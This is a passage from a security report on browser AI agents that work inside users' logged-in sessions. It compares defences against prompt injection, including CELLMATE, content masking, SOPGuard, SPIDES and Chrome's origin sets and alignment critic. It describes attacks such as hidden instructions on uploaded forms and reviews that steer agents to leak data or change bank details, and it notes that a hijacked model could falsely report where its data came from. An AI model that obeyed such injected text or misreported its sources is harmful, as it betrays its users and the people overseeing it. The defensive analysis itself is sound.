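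Fresh authentication works only if the agent can't supply the proof itself. An emailed code fails if the agent can read the mailbox, and a saved password fails if the browser fills it in automatically. A passkey that needs a fingerprint is much better, but the person may still approve the wrong action. A payroll clerk who sees only "Confirm it's you" while an agent is working will probably assume the task requires it. A prompt on the clerk's phone that shows the employee's name and the new account number gives the clerk a chance to notice the fraud. The approval should also cover only that one change, because some sites skip further checks for several minutes after a fresh login, and a hijacked agent could use that time to make more changes.

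Device-bound sessions, which Chrome implements as Device Bound Session Credentials, protect against stolen cookies. The browser creates a cryptographic key and keeps it on the device, ideally in a security chip, and the site issues cookies that last only a few minutes. To renew them, the browser must prove it still has the key, so a cookie that an attacker copies to another computer soon stops working. Device binding doesn't restrain a hijacked agent in the user's own browser, because the key is on that device and the browser renews the cookies as usual.

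### Telling the agent from the user in the logs

If an agent uses the payroll clerk's session, the payroll system's log lists every change under the clerk's name. An investigator can't tell which changes the clerk made, and a dishonest clerk could blame the agent for their own. If the agent has a separate account, the system's ordinary log shows what the agent did.

If the agent has no separate account, the company needs records from the agent's own software. Borah recommends logging every prompt, tool call and tool result. OpenAI gave business customers a log of ChatGPT agent's conversations but not of its individual actions, and provided no audit logs for Atlas. A buyer should ask to see a sample log before a pilot starts. 1Password also records each login it releases to an agent, which at least shows when a session may have begun.

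OpenAI's cloud browser cryptographically signs its web requests, and a site can use published keys to verify that a request came from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. OpenAI presents this as a way for sites to let the agent in. A company could also use the signature in its own applications to record that a change came from the clerk's account through ChatGPT, or to refuse such requests on the page for bank details. The application would still need the session to identify the employee, because the signature only identifies OpenAI's product.

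### The advice to remove the user's cookies, and its cost

Trail of Bits recommends giving an agent's tools a separate browser without the user's cookies. The agent then browses logged out, or with a short login if the user signs in there. In the firm's threat model, the separate browser prevents CTX_IN, where private data enters the conversation, and REV_CTX_IN, where the agent changes something in the user's accounts. It does not prevent INJECTION or CTX_OUT, so a hostile page can still mislead the agent or leak the conversation.

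The auditors admit that this makes the products much less convenient. They also suggest replacing broad tools with one for each service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool, but that could require dozens of tools and would make the agent worse at handling unfamiliar sites.

Many businesses would lose a lot by keeping their agents logged out. OpenAI suggests using its cloud browser to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software, which nobody can do logged out. A separate account doesn't always help, because many applications have only two roles, administrator and ordinary user, and an agent with an ordinary user's account can do almost everything a clerk can. Some suppliers' portals give each customer a single login, so the agent can't have its own.

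Google goes further in a post about Chrome Enterprise, its browser management product, and calls the browser one of the easiest and safest places for employees and agents to work together. Employees signed in to Chrome already have their organisation's access rules, and Chrome has the context of their open tabs and documents. This is convenient, and a managed browser is better than one the organisation can't control. But the organisation wrote those rules for employees, and a rule that lets a clerk edit bank details also lets the clerk's hijacked agent edit them.

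Better models also strengthen the case for logging agents in, but Anthropic still strongly advises against using its Chrome extension for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Anthropic reports that attacks on the extension with Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests that combined known effective techniques. The rate in 2025 was 11.2%, although the two tests may not be comparable. At a 0.08% success rate, 1,000 independent attacks would still have about a 55% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who adapts to the defences may do better than known techniques.

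Vardanyan, the founder of the browser-agent company FillApp, ran an agent on real workflows for a year with full access to logged-in sessions. He concludes that prompt injection makes general-purpose autonomous operation unsafe, and recommends specialised agents whose limits are set in code. His experience shows that companies can put logged-in agents to practical use, but the evidence is one vendor's account of its own product.

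Some agents do have to log in, but few need the user's own session. If an application has no suitable role, it may still let other software connect using a token with narrower permissions, and OpenAI advises using a connected app instead of the browser when one supports the task. The company can also split the work. For example, an agent with no login can prepare a file of invoice corrections for the clerk to check and import. If neither option is possible, the company has to control the agent's individual requests while it is logged in.

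### What the vendors offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have products that can work in the user's signed-in browser. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer browsers that start without the user's logins.

| Product | Logins at the start | How the agent gets more |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | None of the user's | The user signs in through a secure form |
| ChatGPT's built-in desktop browser | None from the user's Chrome profile | The user signs in |
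| OpenAI's Codex extension for Chrome | The user's existing sessions | Any further login in that browser |
| Claude Cowork's built-in browser | None, unless the user imports them | The user signs in or imports cookies |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's existing sessions | 1Password, if the user has connected it, or any further login in that browser |
| Gemini in Chrome | The user's existing sessions | Google Password Manager, with permission |

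A browser that starts with no logged-in sessions can accumulate them. In July 2026, OpenAI still limited the cloud browser to public sites that required no login. The browser now signs in to sites and stays signed in for later tasks until the login expires or the user clears that site's data. A user who logs the agent in to an accounting system on Monday may therefore expose that system to a hostile page the agent reads on Thursday during an unrelated task. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns users to check which account is active before letting ChatGPT continue, and says ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome when an existing session there would help.

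Claude Cowork's built-in browser is separate from the user's own, but when first opened it offers to import cookies from another browser, which copies over existing sessions. According to Anthropic, every site in the import list starts selected. The list puts banking, email and sign-in-provider sites first and labels them, but the user has to deselect them. Someone who clicks through without reading could give the agent almost every session it would have had in Chrome, including the identity provider's.

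Cookie import is on by default on Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic, except in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. An owner can turn it off, but the change can take an hour to reach an app that is already running. Cookies already imported remain until they expire or the user clears them, so the owner should also tell users to clear their browsing data. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* states that the 1Password integration is off by default on these plans.

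Google has focused on permissions within the signed-in browser. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use your Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that Gemini Spark, Google's assistant for longer tasks, can now also use Chrome's signed-in accounts and saved passwords if the user allows it. It returns control to the user before payments.

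In all six products in the table, the agent normally logs in to a website as the user. Microsoft has done more to give agents their own identities. Windows can run an agent under a separate local account, and Entra Agent ID, announced in 2025, gives AI agents their own entries in a company's directory, where administrators can assign and remove their access. A directory identity helps only with applications that accept it. For a supplier's portal with its own passwords, someone has to ask the supplier for a second account, and the agent uses a person's login until the supplier provides one.

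## Limiting an agent that has to be logged in

The payroll clerk's agent needs a live session to enter hours, but the same session lets it change bank details. An administrator would like a rule that allows the first action and blocks the second. Researchers have proposed several ways to enforce such rules, and Google has built some of its own into Chrome. The designs differ mainly in whether they inspect the sites the agent has read, the request the browser is about to send, or the source of the text that led to the action.

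### Why rules on clicks fail

Rules about an agent's own actions, such as click, type and navigate, are hard to make effective because, as Meng and colleagues point out, a click has no fixed meaning. The same click might open a link or delete an account. Naming the button instead of its position helps only a little, because the page's scripts and the site's server determine what the button does, and the software around the agent can't work that out before the click. A hostile page can also swap one button for another after the agent has captured the page but before the click arrives.

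Rules on navigation have a similar weakness. To stop the theft from Hacker News described earlier, an administrator might forbid the agent to navigate there. When Meng's team tried this kind of block in preliminary experiments with Browser Use, an open-source agent, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. The rule covered the command for opening an address but not the click, and there are too many routes to any page to list and block them all.

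An outbound allowlist would have blocked both routes, because it checks the destination regardless of how the agent got there. But it can't distinguish between two operations on a permitted site, and the payroll administrator needs a control that can.

### Limiting requests by what the agent has read

Trail of Bits proposes restricting an agent according to where its information came from. Under the firm's extended same-origin rule, the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, and the number of origins on it determines what the agent may request next.

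| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Several | None |

Each attached file counts as a separate origin. The rule is strictest when there are several origins, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output.

The rule would have stopped the auditors' own cross-site leak. The attacker's document would have been the only origin on the list, so the agent could not have opened the site that showed the user's name. Unlike most of the later designs, the rule needs no labels or other help from websites.

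But it would prevent a lot of ordinary work. An agent that had read one shop's page couldn't open a competitor's. If the browser applied the rule to redirects, a company login could fail too, because single sign-on sends the browser to the identity provider and back. Web search is especially awkward, since a results page contains text from many sites. Trail of Bits recommends treating search as a source with several origins and allowing it only when the list is empty. Read strictly, this advice would let an agent search once and answer from the results page, but not open any of the results.

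The rule also does not prevent theft within a single site, as in the auditors' Instagram attack. Trail of Bits offers the rule as a long-term proposal that needs more research, and gives no test results.

### Chrome's origin sets and its critic

Google's design lets an agent use several sites if they are relevant to the task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins that the browser keeps for each session. Gemini can read content from the read-only origins, and can also click and type on the read-writable ones. If a user asks for a recipe's ingredients to be added to a shopping basket, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable. A hijacked agent could then send what it had read to the grocer, but not to a site the attacker chose.

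A gating function decides whether an origin is relevant to the task before Chrome adds it to a set. The function doesn't see web content, so a page can't use its content to get its own origin added. Chrome is also meant to withhold from the model any frame whose origin is outside the sets, such as an unrelated advertisement.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the main model proposes against the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered page text, which keeps injected instructions from reaching it directly. When the critic rejects an action, the main model plans again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. A separate check that uses no model restricts the web addresses Gemini composes to known public ones. This should stop Gemini from opening an address containing a stolen name.

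Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, wrote in December 2025 that the first release used a simpler version of the gating and tracked only the read-writable set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests a month or two later found that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other origins, which is consistent with that account. The tests don't show what Chrome does now. A security team can get some idea by placing a frame from an unrelated site in a harmless test page and asking Gemini to describe the page. If the answer includes the frame's content, either Chrome isn't enforcing the read-only set or the gating function has classified the frame as relevant.

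Even the full design has two weaknesses. First, the sets apply to whole origins, so an agent allowed to send mail from a site can also delete mail there. Second, the critic is a language model that can misjudge actions, and an attacker who controls the main model chooses which actions it reviews. If the user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice and a hostile page supplies a different account number, the critic could approve the payment because entering an account number looks like part of the task. Parker gives no attack success rate, and Zenity's researchers got past whatever layers Chrome had when they deleted live servers through Gemini.

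### Checking requests instead of clicks

CELLMATE, the system that Meng's team built, gives finer control within a site. Any change an agent makes on a website normally has to reach the site's server as an HTTP request, and requests have more stable meanings than clicks. On GitLab, a code-hosting service, a POST request to gitlab.com/-/user_settings/ssh_keys adds a login key to the user's account, whether the agent reached the form through a menu, a link or a search engine.

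CELLMATE needs two sets of information about each site. An agent sitemap, which the site's developers or a trusted third party would write, matches requests to named actions such as "ViewCart" or "PlaceOrder". A set of policies then allows or denies each action, or allows it on a condition. When a user gives the agent a task, the system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task and predicts which sites it involves. "Buy a coffee maker" names no shop, so the agent gets no access at all.
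2. For each site, the model picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish. It sees the task and the policies but no web pages, so an injected instruction can't influence the choice.
3. The user reviews the policies and confirms them.
4. A browser extension checks every request from the agent's session against the confirmed policies and blocks those that break them. It also blocks requests to unrelated sites.

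Conditions can be tricky to enforce. To apply a $50 limit to an Amazon order, the extension needs the total, which appears on the checkout page but not in the request that places the order. It therefore monitors the page and stores the latest total. A hijacked agent could still place two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count order requests and allow only one.

The researchers tested the blocking with tasks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents. WASP's own injections succeeded too rarely to be a useful test, working less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models they tried. The researchers instead wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted the benchmark's GitLab attack goals, as if the attacker already controlled the agent completely. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. The attacks included deleting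 projects, stealing access tokens and registering the attacker's login key, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts.

All 12 attacks needed actions that the policies forbade. CELLMATE has no defence against misuse of a permitted action, as Meng's team acknowledges. An agent allowed to comment on issues can be made to post something false or confidential. In the payroll system, a policy that permits entering hours but forbids changing bank details would have stopped the hidden instruction on the uploaded form. However, a hijacked agent could still enter 80 hours for somebody who worked 40.

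In a separate test on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, three models from 2025 each chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in every category. In one mistake, a model asked to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist chose the policy for adding items to a shopping cart under a price limit. Choosing too few policies only makes the task fail, but choosing too many gives a hijacked agent extra access unless the user catches the mistake at the confirmation step. The models did less well when a shopping policy also needed a value such as a maximum price, getting both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of those tasks.

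The extension added one or two seconds (7.25% to 15%, depending on the size of the sitemap) to a series of 11 page visits that otherwise took about 14 seconds. Waiting for the model usually takes longer. Writing the sitemaps is a larger burden. The team wrote a GitLab sitemap of 51 entries by hand, and somebody has to update such a list whenever the application changes. If an entry is missing or wrong, the agent has only whatever protection it had before. CELLMATE also can't yet check what a page sends over WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates.

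### Hiding text that strangers wrote

CELLMATE checks what a request does, but not whether an attacker's text caused it. Other designs are meant to keep that text away from the model that acts. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between a privileged model, which plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model, which reads that content but has no tools.

This is hard to arrange for a browser agent, which has to see a page to use it. A shop's page, for example, shows the "Buy" button next to reviews that anybody could have written. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide such text from the agent. Someone marks the areas that hold text the site's owner can't vouch for, and the software replaces each one with a placeholder, such as "user comment", before the agent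 sees the page. The buttons and menus stay visible.

When a task depends on the hidden text, the agent sends the quarantined model the placeholder's number, a question and the type of answer it expects. The answer must be a yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a fixed list. In one test task, the user asked how much they had sent to a Sarah M. on Tuesday. The quarantined model could return the amount, but it could not pass on a sentence telling the agent to visit another site.

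The researchers built ten test sites, including a bank, a job board and a travel agency, and gave their agents ten tasks on each. Masking left completion rates about the same. It multiplied the median cost of a task by 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the type of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to read. In a separate test, none of the strengthened versions of WASP's attacks succeeded.

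The design assumes that the site's owner is honest and that every label is correct. When Nikolić's team labelled GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand, 15 to 30 rules per site covered all the untrusted areas. A language model can also infer the labels from a page's structure without reading its text, but the guarantee then depends on the model guessing correctly. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), a paper on a rival design, notes that a single mislabelled element raised the success rate of attacks against masking from 0% to 6%, compared with 8% against a defence that only prompts the model to be careful.

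Masking stops injected instructions but not false information. If the agent asks whether a seller's reviews report any fraud, the seller can write reviews that lead to a "no", and the agent may buy because of that answer. Masking also doesn't stop the agent from leaking confidential text. A customer's address in an official part of the page is trusted, so the agent sees it and can copy it into a public comment.

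### Tracking where the data came from

SOPGuard, the system in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, is aimed at that second problem. It lets the agent read everything but remembers where each piece of data came from, and checks before the agent writes any of it on a page:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label that gives the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The result inherits their labels.
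3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, the browser pauses and asks the user whether to go ahead.

The second step makes SOPGuard less restrictive than Trail of Bits' rule. If the agent read a payslip an hour ago and is now replying to a GitHub comment, there is no reason to interrupt, because the reply contains nothing from the payslip. A system that counted every origin in the history would raise an alarm anyway.

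To measure the problem, the researchers built SOPBench, a set of imitation websites on which an agent handles private data and then visits a page on another site. Every product they tested, including Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, sometimes copied the private data to the second site when its page contained an injection. Data also leaked without an attacker in one setup. The researchers put a private page in a frame inside a public one and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise the page and write the summary in a text box on it. The summary included the private data in every run. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other without an injection.

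After the researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, the violation rate fell to zero in all their settings. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the completion rate hardly changed. The inferred labels were also quite accurate. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the true and inferred sets of origins had an average overlap of at least 0.955, where 1 means they were identical.

SOPGuard's weakness is that the same model does the work and reports where its data came from. SOPBench's injections are designed to make the agent copy private data. An attacker who knew about SOPGuard would also try to make the model report that the data had no particular source, and a hijacked model's reports are unreliable. SOPGuard also ignores anything that stays within one origin, and it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from deleting a file or placing an order, since neither involves writing another site's data.

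### SPIDES and the shop page

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with data tracking that is done outside the model. Zverev had already seen the limits of masking as one of the two lead authors of the masking paper.

In SPIDES, each element of a page has two labels, which the site's operator writes into the page's code. The integrity label records whether the operator vouches for the content. The reader label lists who may receive it, which can be everyone, or the user and named origins. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public, regardless of its labels.

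The agent's conversation also has a pair of labels. It starts as trusted and public, and SPIDES tightens the labels as the agent reads more and never loosens them. If the conversation's permitted readers are the set R and the agent reads something whose permitted readers are the set S, the new set is R ∩ S, the readers in both. Any untrusted text makes the whole conversation untrusted.

The paper's example is a shop page for a pair of earphones, with three pieces of content:

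| Content | Vouched for by the shop? | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| "Aurora Buds, £79.00" | Yes | Everybody |
| A five-star review that tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions and email an address at evil.io | No | Everybody |
| "Saved card ••4471" | Yes | The user and shop.com |

An ordinary agent reads the product name and price, the card, and the review, including the instruction in it. Under SPIDES, the agent at first sees the product name and price, but only placeholders for the review and the card, because reading either would make the conversation's labels more restrictive.

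Suppose the user has asked the agent to buy the earphones with the saved card. To check that it has the right card, the agent asks SPIDES to reveal the second placeholder. After that, only the user and shop.com are permitted to read the conversation. The review stays hidden, so the agent has read nothing written by a stranger and can click "Buy" without asking anyone.

Suppose it reveals the review as well. The instruction then reaches the model, which may well obey it. But the conversation is now untrusted, so the agent needs the user's approval to click "Buy" in the shop or, if the user's mail site is on the trusted list, to click "Send" there. The agent can still type the card's digits into a form on shop.com, which is allowed to have them, but it needs the user's approval to type them on any other site.

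If the user only wants to know what the review says, the agent can avoid all this. It has a quarantined model summarise the review, and SPIDES passes the summary to the user without showing it to the agent.

The rules behind the example use two conditions. The trusted-action condition holds if neither the conversation nor what the agent is about to send contains untrusted text. The permitted-flow condition holds if the destination may receive all the confidential data involved. That is, the destination o must belong to R ∩ A, where R is the set of readers permitted to see the conversation and A is the set permitted to see any hidden data in the message.

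| Action | On a site the user trusts | On any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Type text or choose an option without submitting | Either condition | Either condition |
| Click, submit a form or open an address | Trusted-action condition | Either condition |
| Run code in the page | Always blocked | Always blocked |

When an action fails its test, SPIDES prompts the user. The rule for clicks is strict on trusted sites because the user has accounts there. SPIDES treats any click on those sites as one that could be harmful, without distinguishing between opening a link and deleting an account, and checks only whether a stranger's text could have caused it.

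Administrators may be surprised that the test for typing lets an agent that has read nothing untrusted send confidential data to any site, even one outside the data's list of readers. The rationale is that the user must have wanted the data sent, because no attacker could have influenced the agent. This protects against attackers but not against the model's own mistakes.

### How SPIDES performed

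Zverev and colleagues built a benchmark called MicroNet, a closed imitation of the web with 28 linked sites and 470 pages. It has 56 attacks and 56 benign tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. Half the attacks are meant to leak private data, and half are meant to make the agent do something harmful in the user's account. The injections come from hostile sites, from user posts on trusted sites, and from frames such as advertisements.

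The test assumes a very strong attacker. In most of the attacks, once an injected instruction reached the model that acts, the researchers replaced the model's choice of actions with a fixed sequence that served the attacker, so those results don't depend on how well each model resists injected instructions. The researchers ran everything five times with each of five current models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

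| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 58–96% | about 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | about 58–93% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% | about 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

The ranges cover the five models. The approximate figures are weighted averages of the rates the paper gives separately for different kinds of task and attack.

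SPIDES' lowest completion rate, 67.1%, was with Claude Opus 5.5, which completed about 58% of the tasks with no defence. The undefended rate was low partly because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some responses when the model saw login details or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some refusals by hiding some of that material from the main model. The largest drop in completion rate was with GPT-5.6 Terra, from about 88% to 77%.

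Masking stopped all 50 attacks that used injected instructions. It failed only among the other six, in which the attacker supplied false data for the agent to act on. Between 43% and 63% of the runs of those six attacks succeeded. The test was also less demanding for these six, because the researchers couldn't script in advance how a model would use false data and so let the models respond normally. SPIDES' zero success rate for these attacks is therefore weaker evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

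There are other reasons to be cautious about the zero result. The researchers built the benchmark for SPIDES, their own system, and wrote the labels themselves, so every page had the markup SPIDES requires. They also assumed that users never approve a harmful request. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and real users who see that many will sometimes click without reading. With SPIDES, a task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42, about twice as much as with no defence.

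The guarantee depends on site operators labeling content correctly. If a shop labels a review as its own text, SPIDES shows the agent the injected instruction and still marks the conversation as trusted. If the user leaves their bank off the trusted list, SPIDES treats their balance as public. Even with correct labels, SPIDES can't distinguish a private message to a colleague from a public post on the same social network, because its reader list contains only whole origins.

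### Should the same-origin policy apply to agents?

Trail of Bits argues for extending the same-origin policy partly because it thinks attacks on browser agents closely resemble the attacks that scripts used to make across sites, which browser makers spent decades learning to contain. It also argues that inventing something new would mean repeating many of the old mistakes. Developers already understand origins, and a browser can identify one without help from the site or a model.

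Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the policy is neither sufficient nor necessary. They support each claim with a case from MicroNet, which they ran 25 times against SOPGuard and SPIDES.

A test attack showed that SOPGuard isn't sufficient. A direct message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Because the data never left the site, SOPGuard didn't require approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile form but blocked the click on "Save changes" because the agent had already read a stranger's message.

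One test showed that an agent can carry harmless data between sites without interrupting the user. The agent had to check a speaker's discount on a deals site against its normal price on a shopping search engine, which meant carrying the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard interrupted the user in every run, while SPIDES finished 21 of the 25 runs without asking.

The first half of the argument is convincing, and Trail of Bits' own Instagram attack supports it. The second half is weaker as a practical objection. An origin rule does interrupt people more than it needs to, but the alternative depends on labels that almost no website has. Until sites provide them, the origin rule may be the best protection available, despite the unnecessary interruptions.

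SPIDES still relies on origins, since its trusted list and its reader labels are both lists of origins. The disagreement is over whether the browser should treat a whole site as one unit, and the answer depends on whether anyone will label the site's parts.

Zverev's team compares the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for people who use screen readers. Iqbal doubts that sites will provide the labels, since they have adopted even established security markup slowly and incompletely. He also doubts that they can, because third-party scripts, such as those for advertisements and chat windows, write content into a page as it loads, and the site's owner often doesn't know what they will write. On 1,270 real pages, he found that browsers attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. This is also a problem for Chrome's origin sets, because hiding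 unrelated frames doesn't hide an advertisement that a script has written into the main page.

INTACT records which script created or changed each page element, so it doesn't need site operators to label untrusted content. It shows the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the "Buy" button. In a test on 1,091 captured pages, 12.8% of attacks got past the planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent. With INTACT, those attacks could at most produce a request for the user's consent. However, INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server sends, so it wouldn't mark a hostile review as untrusted if the shop stored and served it. Operators' labels handle that case well, because the shop knows which parts of its pages customers wrote. Combining the two methods might work better than using either alone.

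### What an organisation can deploy now

Only Chrome's defences come in a finished product, and they protect only Google's own agent. A company that already manages Chrome can use them at little extra cost, but it shouldn't rely on them to separate two operations on the same site.

CELLMATE is available as an open-source Chrome extension and works with any agent. It is a research prototype, and the company has to write a sitemap and policies for each application, which is reasonable for one or two important applications but not for the whole web. The administrator also has to stop the agent from installing extensions or changing browser settings, which Chrome's enterprise policies can do.

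The code for SOPGuard, Untrusted Content Masking and SPIDES is also public. SOPGuard needs no labels, so a team could try it in BrowserOS immediately. The other two need labels, but they are useful for internal applications because the company operates those sites and can add the labels itself. For example, it can label the free-text fields in its own expenses system as untrusted, and it probably knows where they all are. For software it rents, it has to ask the supplier to add labels or use inferred ones, which don't provide the same guarantee. SPIDES works from text snapshots of pages, so it doesn't suit an agent that relies on screenshots.

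Trail of Bits' rule has no ready-made version, but an administrator can get much of its effect with the tools described earlier. If each task starts in a fresh browser that can reach only one site and the hosts that site depends on, the agent has no second site to steal data from or send data to. This won't work for tasks that need several sites.

For a system like payroll, the most practical choice may be to check requests outside the browser. If the company runs the application behind an authenticating gateway, the gateway can refuse any request from the agent's login that changes bank details and allow those that enter hours. This is CELLMATE's idea with a much shorter list, and a program that escapes from the agent's browser can't disable the gateway. The developers should first check whether the application saves hours and bank details in the same request. If it does, the gateway has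 to compare the submitted bank details with the stored ones and refuse the request if they differ. A hijacked agent could still enter the wrong hours, so somebody should review the totals before payday.

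## How fast a hijacked agent acts and how fast it can be stopped

Reviewing the payroll totals works because payday is days away. Forwarding an email or deleting a server takes effect immediately, so whether anyone can stop the agent in time depends on how fast it works and how fast the organisation can cut it off.

### Seconds per step

In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed current models on 50 desktop tasks, using the same virtual machine setup. Current agents often send several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing a name and pressing Enter, so the researchers counted both batches and individual actions. The speeds in the last two columns are ratios of the paper's averages.

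| Model, at low reasoning effort | Time per task | Batches | Actions | Seconds per batch | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86 s | 14.0 | 23.8 | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 s | 5.9 | 19.1 | 15 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 127 s | 16.6 | 20.0 | 8 | 9 |

Astra takes more than twice as long per batch of actions as Opus, but its batches are larger, so seconds per step alone would make it look slower than it is. Limiting Astra to one action per response at its "xhigh" reasoning setting raised the average task time from 127 to 183 seconds.

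Browser agents seem to work at a similar pace. In a run that Vardanyan timed, an agent took 43 actions in 23 calls over 159 seconds, or about 16 actions a minute. Agents were recently much slower. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes one that needed more than 40 minutes for a 50-step task, or more than 48 seconds a step.

Browser agents will probably get faster. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) reports web agents that need less than half a second of model time per step. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) built a controller that cut the median delay of a mid-sized model by 85.5% compared with the existing Agent S3. Both are research systems measured on test tasks, but their results are a good reason to re-estimate an agent's speed when its model or software changes.

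### Scripts, parallel tabs and a five-second takeover

An agent can act without consulting the model before every click. In *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling*, Winston, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short program for the whole task, using ready-made functions such as one that lists restaurants. This cut the average task time on an imitation of Gmail from 134 seconds to 10, and across five applications it was about ten times faster than browsing step by step.

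Winston's team built those functions from recordings of earlier runs, so an attacker can't assume they exist for an unfamiliar site. An agent that can run its own code in a page, as Claude for Chrome could in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, may not need them. The injected instruction could include a script that sends requests directly to the site as fast as the site accepts them.

Parallel tabs speed up an agent less predictably. Winston and colleagues also built a scheduler that chooses whether to work through a task in sequence, divide it among several browser workers, or have several workers attempt it and take the first valid result. It was 2.4 times as fast as OpenAI's agent. Dividing the work helps with independent jobs, such as copying messages from ten folders, but not when an agent has to request a password reset, wait for the email and then enter the code.

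The fastest reported attack is Zenity's demonstration at Black Hat, which used a calendar invitation to take over a PC through Comet in about five seconds, according to SC Media. That is shorter than the average batch for any model in the table, so the attack probably needed very few actions. The demonstration was rehearsed and Perplexity has since fixed the flaw, so it shows how fast an attack can be but is weak evidence of the usual speed. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says the risk with these browsers is "that the AI will do something fast".

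### How long the defence takes

An alert appears only after the application logs the event, the log reaches the monitoring system, and a rule matches it. Each stage can take seconds or minutes, depending on how the company has set it up. Then somebody has to notice the alert and decide what to do.

A person can take more than half a minute just to decide whether to allow an agent's action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to approve or deny requests from an agent. With the request already in front of them, their median decision time was between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much information the prompt gave. At the speeds in the table, an agent that didn't wait for the answer could take between two and eleven more actions in that time.

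Cutting off access takes longer than many administrators expect. When an administrator disables an account, three kinds of access can end at different times:

1. New logins stop almost immediately, because the identity provider refuses them.
2. An access token that the provider has already issued can go on working until it expires. Many applications check the token's signature and expiry time themselves and don't ask the provider about each request.
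3. An application that has started its own session keeps accepting its own cookie until that session ends, unless it supports a sign-out message from the provider.

Microsoft documents a default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes for access tokens from Entra, its identity service. Applications that support continuous access evaluation can reject a token sooner, though Microsoft says this may take up to 15 minutes. Google and Okta also let administrators end a user's sessions, but that doesn't necessarily end the sessions that other applications have started. Because the delay varies by application, a company should measure it by signing a test account in to every important application, disabling the account, and recording how long each application takes to deny access as the tester keeps using it.

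None of this happens reliably within a minute. Only controls that apply before an action takes effect work that quickly. These are keeping the agent out of logged-in sessions, blocking addresses at the firewall, refusing requests at the gateway, requiring approval, and delaying actions. Logs and alerts mostly limit what happens afterwards, which can still help a lot because an attacker may keep using a stolen session for hours.

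### When Chrome asks the user

A confirmation prompt pauses the agent until a person answers, so the agent's speed no longer matters. This works only if the prompt appears and the person reads it. Parker describes three kinds of confirmation for Gemini in Chrome.

| What triggers it | Who decides | What the user is asked |
|---|---|---|
| Opening certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones | A fixed list of sites | To confirm before the agent goes there |
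| Signing in with Google Password Manager | The browser, when the agent wants to use a saved login | To allow the sign-in |
| Purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions | A classifier that can make mistakes | To give permission or complete the next step personally |

In Google's example, an agent shopping for T-shirts stops at the payment page. A panel over the shop's page shows the agent's steps so far, a message asking for help and a "Take over task" button. Chrome keeps the list of steps throughout the task, and the user can pause or stop the agent at any time.

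Injected text can't override a fixed list of sites, but a company's payroll site may not be on it. Permission to open a bank's site also doesn't limit what the agent does there, and the sign-in prompt doesn't help if the user is already signed in. In these cases, protection depends on the classifier, which can cover unlisted sites, but Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before sensitive actions. A buyer should test whether Chrome asks before the agent presses "Save" on a bank-details form in the company's own software.

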